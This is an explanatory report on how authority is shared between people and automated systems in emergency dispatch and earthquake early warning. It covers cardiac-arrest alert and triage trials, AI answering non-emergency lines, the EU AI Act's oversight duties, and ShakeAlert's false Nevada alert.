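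Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also suspected that seeing some alerts had taught dispatchers to recognise cardiac arrests better even when the alerts were hidden, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. More trust in the alerts would have limited benefit, because dispatchers who trusted every alert would also act on false ones.

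### If an alert could send a crew

Suppose that a centre takes 100,000 calls a year, 500 of them about cardiac arrests, and that its dispatchers and software are as accurate as Copenhagen's. The software's alerts would divide as follows:

true alerts = 0.85 × 500 = 425

false alarms = 0.026 × 99,500 = 2,587

share of alerts that are true = 425 / (425 + 2,587) ≈ 14%

| In a year | Dispatchers alone | Software alone |
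|---|---|---|
| Arrests found | 388 | 425 |
| Arrests missed | 112 | 75 |
| False alarms | 398 | 2,587 |

The software finds 37 more cardiac arrests, but it raises nearly 60 extra false alarms for each one. While it only advises, there are about seven false alarms a day, and each takes a few seconds of a dispatcher's attention. If every alert sent an ambulance crew, the false alarms would take up about 1,300 crew-hours a year, assuming half an hour per trip.

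Letting dispatchers veto the software's decision to send a crew, as at level 6 of the 1978 scale, would reduce unnecessary trips, but a crew would leave whenever the dispatcher was too busy to object. Even if dispatchers at the invented centre vetoed four out of five false alarms in time, 517 crews a year would still leave unnecessarily. Dispatchers who got used to vetoing false alarms might also veto some real ones.

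False alarms may send fewer extra ambulances than the invented figures suggest, because some concern people who need an ambulance anyway. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised.

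Some emergency services might accept that trade-off. But the estimate covers only ambulances, and the physician-staffed vehicles sent with them are probably scarcer. It also doesn't show how many of the 54 patients would have survived, or who would have waited longer while the crews were out.

With a stricter threshold, the software would raise fewer false alarms but usually miss more arrests. If the invented centre raised specificity to 99 per cent, false alarms would fall to 995. If sensitivity dropped to 75 per cent as a result, the software would find 375 arrests, fewer than the dispatchers find without it. Whoever chooses the threshold sets a limit in advance, and in a system that sends crews automatically, this choice could affect more patients than any dispatcher's veto.

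### Advice that dispatchers followed

The other randomised trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It tested software at two Swedish centres between 2021 and 2024. Dispatchers used the software when one ambulance became free and several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated at highest risk. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose a different patient.

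Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's top-ranked patient in 80.9 per cent of cases when they could see the ranking, and in 54.0 per cent when they couldn't. To judge whether this influence improved their choices, the researchers used the vital signs that ambulance crews later measured. The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, or to one equally sick, in 68.3 per cent of cases with the advice and 62.5 per cent without it. Random choice would have done so in 55.7 per cent.

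The improvement was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make it insignificant. They stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, partly so one of them could finish a thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when the computer withheld the advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

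Both tools were advisory, so their formal authority can't explain why dispatchers responded to them differently. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for a comparison and had to choose a patient. An ambulance was leaving whichever patient they chose, so following the advice required no extra resources. In Copenhagen, an alert interrupted a conversation, and acting on it meant committing a crew and a physician. These differences probably matter, though the trials also differed in their patients and staff training.

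The Swedish trial also provides some evidence on automation bias. The software coloured its mark red when its confidence was high and orange when it was low. Its high-confidence choices were right more often (78.5 per cent, against 67.4 per cent for low-confidence ones), but dispatchers followed both kinds about equally often (81.7 and 80.3 per cent). They apparently didn't check the low-confidence choices more carefully, which is consistent with accepting the software's advice too readily.

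This doesn't prove automation bias, because even the low-confidence advice was right more often than dispatchers who had no advice, so following it could be sensible. If dispatchers had always followed the software's advice, they would have chosen correctly in 72.2 per cent of cases, slightly more than they achieved by sometimes overruling it. Neither trial counted how often dispatchers accepted wrong advice in cases they would have judged correctly alone, which is needed to measure automation bias. Lee and colleagues recommend training and safeguards against automation bias, but their review reports no measurement of it among dispatchers. In Copenhagen, the more visible problem was dispatchers not acting on correct alerts.

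### Software that answers the non-emergency line

American centres are giving software more independence on non-emergency calls, which the same staff often answer between 911 calls. In Snohomish County, a voice program called Ava had taken more than 200,000 of these calls since late 2024. Its supplier, Aurelian, also serves Lake County, Indiana, where the program answered over 35,000 calls in six months, and says it has more than 60 agencies as customers (CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*). People still answer the 911 lines in Snohomish County, Norfolk and San Diego County.

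The main question of authority on these lines is who can transfer a caller to a person. In Norfolk, callers can get transferred by asking for an agent, and the software transfers anyone who needs the police or fire service. In Anoka County, Minnesota, the software transfers callers with a real emergency, and dispatchers check its transcripts afterwards (FOX 9, *Anoka County AI*). A dispatcher told CBS News that staff also watch the details come in, which would help them catch an emergency the software missed if they are free to look (*Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*).

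In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, and the department tested the rules for four months (Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*). Helping write the rules gave dispatchers some authority over calls they would never hear, because they could decide, for example, that any caller who mentioned a weapon should be transferred to them.

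Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that San Diego County's software puts a caller in the queue for a 911 dispatcher when it can't determine how to handle the call. On one day soon after the launch in March 2026, callers sent to dispatchers waited an average of 128 seconds, down from 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. The shorter wait is good progress for non-urgent calls, such as a complaint about a barking dog, but two minutes is still a long wait for someone in an emergency if the software mistakes their call for an unclear one.

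Missed emergencies are the most important failure here, but the results published so far don't measure them. San Diego County reported that almost 20 per cent of non-emergency calls bypassed dispatchers in the first week, and Sparks reported 25 per cent in the first two. Norfolk's figure was over 40 per cent, although its manager gave no data showing that emergency responses had become faster (WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*). These percentages show how much work the software takes off dispatchers, but they would be the same if a few of the diverted callers had needed an ambulance.

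A later study of the Copenhagen software, summarised by Lee and colleagues, linked the cardiac arrests it missed to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. Software on a non-emergency line could fail on the same kinds of calls. People who don't realise how serious their situation is may also be more likely to dial the non-emergency number.

False alarms matter less on non-emergency lines. Suppose that only 10 of 100,000 non-emergency calls a year concern a cardiac arrest and that the software matches the accuracy found in Copenhagen. It would transfer eight or nine of the ten to a person, along with about 2,600 callers who didn't need it. Only about one transfer in 300 would be justified, which would be far too few if the software were sending ambulances. But if each needless transfer takes a dispatcher two minutes, the total is less than 90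 hours a year, which seems a reasonable use of time to catch most of the arrests.

A centre can therefore set a low threshold for transfers. But every needless transfer lowers the percentage of calls the software diverts, which is the figure agencies publish. A manager under pressure to improve that figure may be tempted to make transfers harder.

### What the emergency-number associations recommend

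The US National Emergency Number Association (NENA) wants emergency callers to reach a person. April Heinze, its vice president for operations and standards, said in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* that callers should hear a reassuring, competent and empathetic human voice. She also described centres experimenting with AI to sort 911 calls during a wildfire or a major motorway crash, when hundreds of people may report the same incident. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, also presents automatic triage as a remedy for surges in calls.

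This exception needs careful limits. A caller having a heart attack during a wildfire could sound at first like one more person reporting smoke. The software would have to pick out that caller from hundreds of others when dispatchers are least able to check its work.

APCO International, which represents public-safety communications staff, has set up a working group to write a standard on best practices for AI in emergency centres (APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*). In EENA's advice, Gizikis and Lonergan recommend that centres test software on realistic call data before connecting it to their dispatch systems, and involve the call-takers who will use it. They add that experts may need to train language models before the models give call-takers medical or safety advice. In its February 2025 recommendations, EENA asks users and developers to comply with the EU AI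 Act, and asks centres to share what they learn. It also warns that people could hide deliberate discrimination by claiming that the AI made the assessment.

Lee and colleagues go further and want dispatchers to keep the final decision and the right to override the software. They also want centres to record the software's advice, any override and the final decision. Researchers could use these records to count how often dispatchers accept wrong advice. Centres would also need a fallback procedure for incomplete audio, low-confidence predictions and system failures.

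Copenhagen's software missed a quarter of all calls because of server problems, so dispatchers have to remain able to work without it. A speaker at an APCO summit described how a centre can keep its staff in practice by having them work manually on certain days.

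## The EU AI Act's rules for dispatch and triage systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that supply AI systems (providers) and on organisations that use them (deployers). The duties depend mainly on what a system is for. Software that ranks emergency calls is "high-risk", the most heavily regulated class of systems that the Act allows. From December 2027, the people who oversee a new system of this kind, such as dispatchers, must be able to disregard, override and stop it.

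The Act allocates this authority without a numbered scale. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" but lists no levels, and the preamble says only that autonomy means some independence from human involvement. Article 14 requires human oversight to suit a system's risks, context and level of autonomy, but gives no way to measure that level. To learn its duties, a supplier therefore has to check whether its product's intended use is on a list.

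### Emergency uses on the high-risk list

Point 5(d) of the list in Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch services such as police, firefighters and ambulances, or to prioritize their dispatch. It also covers triage systems for emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) suggest that "emergency calls" can include text messages and video, and that emergency services can include search-and-rescue organisations. Forecasting software, such as a model of how a wildfire may spread, falls under point 5(d) only if its purpose is to decide when or where to send crews.

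A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
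- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, that is, if it automatically uses personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons and register the system.

One of the European Commission's examples, which is close to the rescue robots described earlier, is an incident commander's display that combines data from responders, robots and drones to show casualties' locations and body temperatures. The Commission considers this display exempt because it organises facts without evaluating them for triage. RoboScout's software, which marked who needed help first, would presumably not qualify for the exemption.

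### Two call-handling products

Suppose a company sells two products to emergency centres, a transcriber and a ranker. The transcriber turns calls into text. The ranker analyses audio from callers waiting in the queue, estimates how urgent each case is and moves the most urgent to the top.

| Test | Transcriber | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Does it evaluate calls, dispatch crews or set priorities? | No | Yes, it sorts callers by urgency |
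| Does it profile people? | No need to ask | Arguably, if it infers a patient's health |
| Does an exception apply? | No need to ask | Probably not |
| Result | Outside point 5(d) | High-risk |

According to the draft, a transcriber is outside point 5(d) even if it picks out relevant keywords, but an assistant that listens for keywords suggesting a medical emergency is high-risk because it helps to classify the call. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Printing "not breathing" in bold is probably still transcription, but turning the whole call red begins to classify it.

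This test depends on the product's purpose rather than on how much harm its mistakes could do. Errors like those in the Czech transcription tests could mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong ranking. The purpose can also change after the sale. If a centre began using the transcriber to rank its calls, Article 25 would make the centre the provider of a high-risk system, with heavier duties.

The ranker's supplier would find little support in the draft for arguing that its product is only preparatory because a call-taker still decides what to do. The draft classes an almost identical system as high-risk even though a person still decides whether to prioritise a call. This seems right, because a caller whom the software ranks twentieth has to wait before any call-taker can form a different opinion. The other exceptions fit no better, since judging severity is more than a procedural task and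 nobody has yet done any work on the call that the software could improve or review.

The meaning of "preparatory" is less clear elsewhere. The draft exempts software that interprets weather data to help analysts and a commander decide where to place firefighters in advance. It classes a wildfire system as high-risk if it gives clear recommendations on staffing, even though people make the final decision there too. A supplier could be tempted to rename its recommendations "intelligence" to avoid the high-risk class. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the guidelines treat doubtful cases as high-risk, which should discourage this.

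Voice programs that answer non-emergency lines, like those in American centres, are another difficult case. Their callers haven't dialled an emergency number, but the software has to recognise the few who need an ambulance. A European centre would be unwise to assume that such a program is exempt, since sorting emergencies from other calls is its most important safety function.

### What a human overseer must be able to do

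Article 14 is a design requirement. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", it must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
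- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

For a system that dispatches crews, the five questions about authority get these answers from the Act:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who starts an action? | The Act has no rule, so the software may |
| Who must approve it? | Nobody |
| Who can stop or override it? | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| Who can change the level of autonomy? | The Act has no specific rule, but a centre that substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's duties |
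| Who sets limits in advance? | The provider, through the design and instructions, and the centre within them |

The AI Act requires human approval in one case. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for dispatching ambulances. Software could send a crew without human approval, at level 7 of the 1978 scale, and still comply with Article 14 if an overseer could effectively intervene.

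Software that ranks emergency calls can't reach a safe state just by stopping, as a robot can, because calls keep coming. Its safe state is probably a queue in order of arrival. For automatic dispatch, the safe state is a return to manual dispatch, which works only if enough trained staff are on duty.

### What the emergency centre must do

Oversight controls are of little use if managers don't let anyone use them, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify their rank and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A centre could let every dispatcher override the system, or only the shift supervisor. If only the supervisor can, a dispatcher who spots a mistake has to find the supervisor before the system can be overridden.

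The centre must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If staff have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, the centre must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell employees before it introduces the system, and must tell people that the system helps make decisions about them. For emergency callers, a public notice would be more sensible than a recorded announcement that delays the call. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must cover how human oversight will work.

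These duties fall on organisations and don't give an individual dispatcher the right to overrule the software against an employer's orders. If a manager disciplined staff for every override, the centre would probably breach Article 26, because its overseers would lack real authority, but enforcement would be up to a regulator.

### When product law covers a rescue robot

A rescue robot usually counts as high-risk under a different rule, Article 6(1). This rule applies to AI that is itself a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product.

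*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of "safety component" to a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. On a robot in a collapsed building, software that stops the tracks before they crush a casualty would qualify. A planner meant just to shorten the route would qualify only if its failure could send the robot onto an unstable slab.

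The Omnibus also removed machinery, including most ground robots, from the direct scope of most of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but they need not reflect Article 26. A manufacturer may therefore have to build an override into a robot, but no matching AI rule requires the fire service to give the operator the training and authority to use it. Workplace safety law may fill part of this gap.

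Drones come under aviation law. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it has to take the AI Act's design requirements into account. But if a robot or drone carries software that ranks casualties for treatment, that software could separately fall under point 5(d). Triage software that counts as a medical device may also be high-risk through medical device law.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

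The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Standards and national supervisory bodies were running late, so the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk through product law, they start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 and point 5(d) unchanged.

If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This grace period covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells the first unit of a system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards. A public emergency centre could therefore buy one in 2028 and run it until August 2030 without the controls in Article 14. Centres that want those controls sooner can require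 them in the purchase contract.

The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission invited comments on the drafts until 23 July 2026, according to its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the drafts aren't binding and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the drafts cover only classification. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines matter more to a dispatcher who wants to know what counts as an adequate override.

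### Why clicking "approve" may not be enough

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The choice of which patient an ambulance goes to first is surely significant. The GDPR allows exceptions, so a country could authorise automatic dispatch through a law with suitable safeguards.

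Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the two laws give the human overseer different roles. On its most natural reading, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person in the loop, whom they compare to a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person on the loop who can correct the decision, whom they compare to a switch. On Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, the change from gate to switch comes between levels 5 and 6.

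Suppose software proposes a crew for every call and a dispatcher must click "approve" before the crew leaves. On a busy night, she clicks within a second, without reading. The decision is arguably not "solely" automated, because no crew leaves without her approval. But the caller doesn't get the human judgment she is there to provide. She isn't overseeing the software either, because she has no time to notice its mistakes. Baum and Laux conclude that a trained supervisor who can watch the system and intervene, but isn't needed for each decision, may protect people better.

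Nominal human approval could even leave the caller with fewer rights than a fully automated decision would. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that GDPR protections for solely automated decisions may not apply once a person has some part in the process. An organisation then has a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does.

One reply is that empty approval already fails under Article 22. Wilson and colleagues themselves note that the British privacy regulator, which applies a similar law, requires meaningful human input. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. By analogy, if dispatchers nearly always followed a priority score, a court might treat the score as the decision even if a dispatcher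 had clicked to approve it.

A second objection comes from the text of Article 14. It mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give recommendations to people who then decide, and those people are gates. Its rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it also describes a gate. So the article isn't only about supervisors outside the decision. Baum and Laux partly anticipate this. They say they aren't trying to interpret the Act's own terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles.

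They worry that people are less critical of a process when they take part in it. They propose that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. An emergency centre could use the logs it has to keep for the review. Suppose dispatchers approve 10,000 proposals in a month and refuse five. If a later review finds that 3 per cent of the proposals, or 300, were wrong, the dispatchers approved at least 295 mistakes. The five refusals alone would not show this, because dispatchers would also refuse few proposals from a nearly perfect system.

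The objections limit the argument but do not refute it. Courts and regulators may well reject a meaningless click under either law, but an emergency centre has to design the dispatcher's job before they rule.

### A dispatcher with seconds to act

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the power to intervene, which is all an override button provides, as well as enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly.

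Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which people checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two sets of 41 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Grading is very different from dispatch, but a dispatcher who has to confirm every ranking would face the same problem with more at stake.

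If 30 callers are waiting during a storm, checking the ranker's reasons for each would take five minutes at ten seconds per caller, and the queue would have changed by then. The dispatcher can override any ranking but has time to do so for only a few callers. A single command that returns the whole queue to order of arrival would be easier to use, but it would also discard the correct rankings.

Baum and Laux discuss a similar limit in cars. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand and change the setting after seeing how it works. A centre could likewise decide which calls the software may never move down the queue, such as those where the caller has stopped speaking. It is unclear whether setting limits counts as oversight under Article 14, because the article also requires that people be able to intervene while the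 system is in use. Providers could cite the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that a live veto would take too much time.

In dispatch, the right to reverse a decision is probably more useful than a veto, since a dispatcher can recall an ambulance at any point in an eight-minute drive. But this only corrects the mistake of sending a crew unnecessarily, which the dispatcher can see on the map. A patient whom the software has wrongly ranked last is hard to notice at the bottom of the screen, and recalling an ambulance can't undo the time that patient has already waited. During a surge, a centre would do well to have one call-taker ignore the ranking and answer from the bottom.

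## Earthquake warnings sent without human approval

ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for the American West Coast, sends warnings to millions of phones without human approval, which puts it at level 7 or above on the 1978 scale. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and state agencies. Public alerts began in California in 2019 and in Oregon and Washington in 2021. Many people who need an earthquake warning have less than ten seconds to use it, compared with the minutes a dispatcher has to recall an ambulance.

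### From the first waves to a phone

ShakeAlert detects earthquakes that have already begun and tries to warn people before the damaging waves reach them. The first waves, called P-waves, travel at about 6 kilometres per second and rarely do harm. The slower S-waves and surface waves do most of the damage, and USGS gives their speed as about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) per second. A warning can arrive before them because data networks are much faster than any of these waves.

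McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, describe the chain from sensor to alert:

1. About 1,400 seismic stations send continuous readings to four processing centres.
2. Once at least four stations have detected P-waves, a program estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Other programs revise the estimate as more data arrive.
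3. Another program predicts how strongly the ground will shake in each area.
4. If the magnitude and the shaking pass preset thresholds, the system publishes a message, and licensed partners such as app makers and railways act on it.

Magnitude measures an earthquake's size, while intensity measures the shaking at one place. The thresholds for sending a warning use both, and they vary with how the warning reaches a phone.

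| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, the government's messages to mobile phones | 5.0 | 4 (light) |
| MyShake, an app from the University of California, Berkeley | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android phones, silent notification | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| Android phones, loud alarm | 4.5 | 5 (moderate) |

Some partners connect the messages to machinery. When Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which runs trains around San Francisco, triggers the system in a drill, its trains automatically slow to 27 miles per hour, and then all of them stop briefly (BART, *October 16*, 2025). BART reports that the system also activated when a real earthquake struck near Napa in 2014, when no trains were running. Other automatic actions include closing pipeline valves and opening fire-station doors before they can jam (USGS, *ShakeAlert®—Communication, Education,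 Outreach and Technical Engagement Strategic Vision*).

### Why there is no time to ask

Suppose that the damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometres per second, slightly slower than the USGS figure, and that a town lies 50 kilometres from where the earthquake starts:

arrival time = 50 / 3.5 ≈ 14 seconds

McGuire and colleagues report that the first alert typically goes out four to six seconds after the earthquake begins, if it is shallow and there are plenty of stations nearby. Many people receive it half a second to five seconds later. With five seconds for detection and two for delivery, the town gets

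warning time = 14 − 5 − 2 = 7 seconds

People need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop to the floor, get under cover and hold on, so a seven-second warning is enough only for those who react quickly. If a seismologist first spent 30 seconds checking the data, the phones would sound 23 seconds after the waves arrived. A five-second veto window would cut the warning to two seconds.

| Distance | Waves arrive after | Warning without a check | Warning after a 30-second check |
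|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 s | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 s | 7 s | None |
| 100 km | 29 s | 22 s | None |
| 150 km | 43 s | 36 s | 6 s |
| 290 km | 83 s | 76 s | 46 s |

These figures treat the earthquake as a single point near the surface, and the strongest shaking may come some time after the first damaging waves. Warnings in real earthquakes have still been short. McGuire and colleagues report that in the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, places with strong shaking (intensity 6) had up to 23 seconds of warning, places with severe shaking (intensity 8) had at most 12, and some had none. Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025).

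For five seconds after the first alert, the software alerts no one more than 100 kilometres from the earthquake, because early magnitude estimates tend to be too high and people further away have more time before the shaking arrives. In the Ojai earthquake of August 2023, the first estimate was magnitude 6.0, but the true magnitude was 5.1. The pause kept needless app alerts from reaching San Diego and Fresno.

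### Authority before and after the alert

Nobody approves individual alerts, so people control ShakeAlert mostly by setting limits in advance. USGS and the three states' emergency agencies set the minimum thresholds. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's criteria for an "imminent threat" restrict what can be sent as a Wireless Emergency Alert. Within these limits, each partner decides whom to alert and which machines should respond.

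A threshold that people set long before an earthquake can determine whether millions of others receive an alert. On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck a remote part of Mendocino County, California. More than 4 million people received an alert, according to a USGS scientist quoted in WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026). Many of them lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and felt almost nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes this to the minimum delivery threshold of "weak" shaking.

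Partners also choose how drastic an automatic action should be. BART slows its trains, which limits the harm from a false alert because a slowed train can soon speed up again. The railway runs its quarterly drills with passengers on board, so one false alert a year would probably disrupt service no more than a drill. A factory operator who would lose a day's production by shutting down might reasonably set a higher threshold, or have the alert only sound an alarm.

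The nearest equivalent to an operator is the USGS seismologist on watch, who can correct or cancel an alert only after it has gone out. People who receive the alert decide whether to take cover, and they can delete an app they find annoying. Nobody has time to change the level of automation during an earthquake, so USGS or a partner would have to alter the software or its settings beforehand.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that first responders who receive an alert could retreat to a safe place. For a team searching a damaged building during aftershocks, seven seconds of warning is too little for the robot's operator or the team leader to radio the incident commander and ask what to do. The commander would have to give the order in advance, for example by telling everyone at the briefing to move under a marked beam whenever the alarm sounds.

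### The Nevada earthquake that didn't happen

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Partners delivered the alert as Wireless Emergency Alerts, through MyShake and through phones' own operating systems (USGS, 2026). People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles (290 kilometres) away, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on (KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*). Residents of Lyon County, Nevada, near the supposed epicentre, also received the alert, according to a county statement quoted by 2 News Nevada (2025).

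USGS traced the false alert to five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software classified the combined signals as an earthquake, and the safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), the director of Nevada's seismological laboratory had suggested soon after the alert that a faulty power system at one station was the cause. USGS doesn't mention power in its account, though a power failure could have caused the communications fault.

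The four-station minimum is supposed to prevent one bad instrument from setting off an alert, but it gives much less protection if several stations can fail together. Suppose that each of four stations has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading in a certain period. If the faults are independent, the chance that all four do so is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a trillion

But if a single fault with the same probability affects three of the stations, only one more has to go wrong:

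0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

The numbers are invented, but they show why counting stations is a poor safeguard unless the software also takes account of what they share.

ShakeAlert's chief scientist explained that staff on round-the-clock watch checked the data after the alert went out, decided that it was false and had it removed from the agency's web pages (FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025)). The USGS account doesn't describe this process. The web page changed within moments, but only people who looked there could have learned so quickly that the alert was false. USGS announced the cancellation on X at 8:45, 39 minutes after the alert (SFist, 2025), and MyShake's developers posted their own statement at 9:55 (KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*).

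In January, USGS was still "working to integrate changes", including to how the software recognises and processes false triggers. It listed none as complete, and it intended to keep the requirement for extremely rapid detection.

A human check might have spared the Bay Area the false alert. People 290 kilometres away would still have had 46 seconds of warning after a 30-second delay, so USGS could alert nearby phones at once and hold distant alerts until a seismologist had checked them. But a seismologist may need more than 30 seconds to recognise a communications fault, and USGS would have to decide whether to send the alert if nobody answered in time. Raising the intensity threshold for distant phones would be simpler. San Francisco residents would have lost nothing by not being alerted, because even a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada would not have endangered them.

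Hawaii's false missile alert shows that having a person send a warning doesn't provide a way to correct it. On 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The employee believed the threat was real, and the agency didn't require a second officer to confirm the alert, according to the federal inquiry's findings quoted in the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. At 8:09 a.m., two minutes after the alert, the agency told the governor it was false (WABE's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*). Yet the agency took 13 minutes to post a correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one through the emergency alert channels, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the federal communications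 regulator. The FCC blamed the delay on the lack of a standard system for corrections, The Journal reported. The agency has since prepared a correction template, which an automated system could use just as well.

### How many false alerts to accept

The case for tolerating false alerts is that they usually cost much less than missed ones. An alert is worth sending if

chance of damaging shaking × harm a warning would prevent > cost of the alert

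If a timely warning prevents 100 times as much harm as the alert itself causes, the system should send one whenever the chance of damaging shaking is above 1 per cent. Sending alerts could then be right even if nearly all of them proved needless.

ShakeAlert appears to have missed earthquakes more often than it has sent false alerts. The Congressional Research Service reports that between October 2019 and September 2023 it missed 12 earthquakes because it misjudged their location or magnitude. A USGS official quoted by KQED said the December alert was the first for an earthquake that didn't happen. MyShake had by then delivered more than 170 real alerts. In April 2026, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Lyon County and triggered a notification across the region (ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026)). If USGS had responded to the false alert by ignoring its Nevada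 stations, it might have detected this earthquake later or missed it.

McGuire and colleagues found that USGS could raise the magnitude threshold to about 5.5 without making warnings of large earthquakes worse. This would stop alerts for many small earthquakes, but not the false alert in December, when the software estimated a magnitude of 5.9. Raising the intensity threshold would weaken warnings more, because warning times drop sharply between intensity 4 and intensity 5. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom compared alerting strategies using 143 earthquakes and found that, with the best thresholds, most of the people alerted unnecessarily would still feel some shaking. This might make the alert seem less like a mistake.

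The main objection is that too many needless alerts could make people less likely to take cover the next time. The formula above treats each alert separately, so it doesn't count any resulting loss in the value of later warnings. McGuire and colleagues expect heavy over-alerting to cause such "alert fatigue", but they note that researchers don't yet understand its effects in earthquake warning.

People may also respond dangerously to a warning. In June 2026, a man in Caracas ran outside after his Android phone warned him of a major earthquake, WTOP News reports. He had plenty of time and was unharmed, but people who run during strong shaking risk falls and injuries from debris. Even a false alert could hurt someone who rushes down a staircase.

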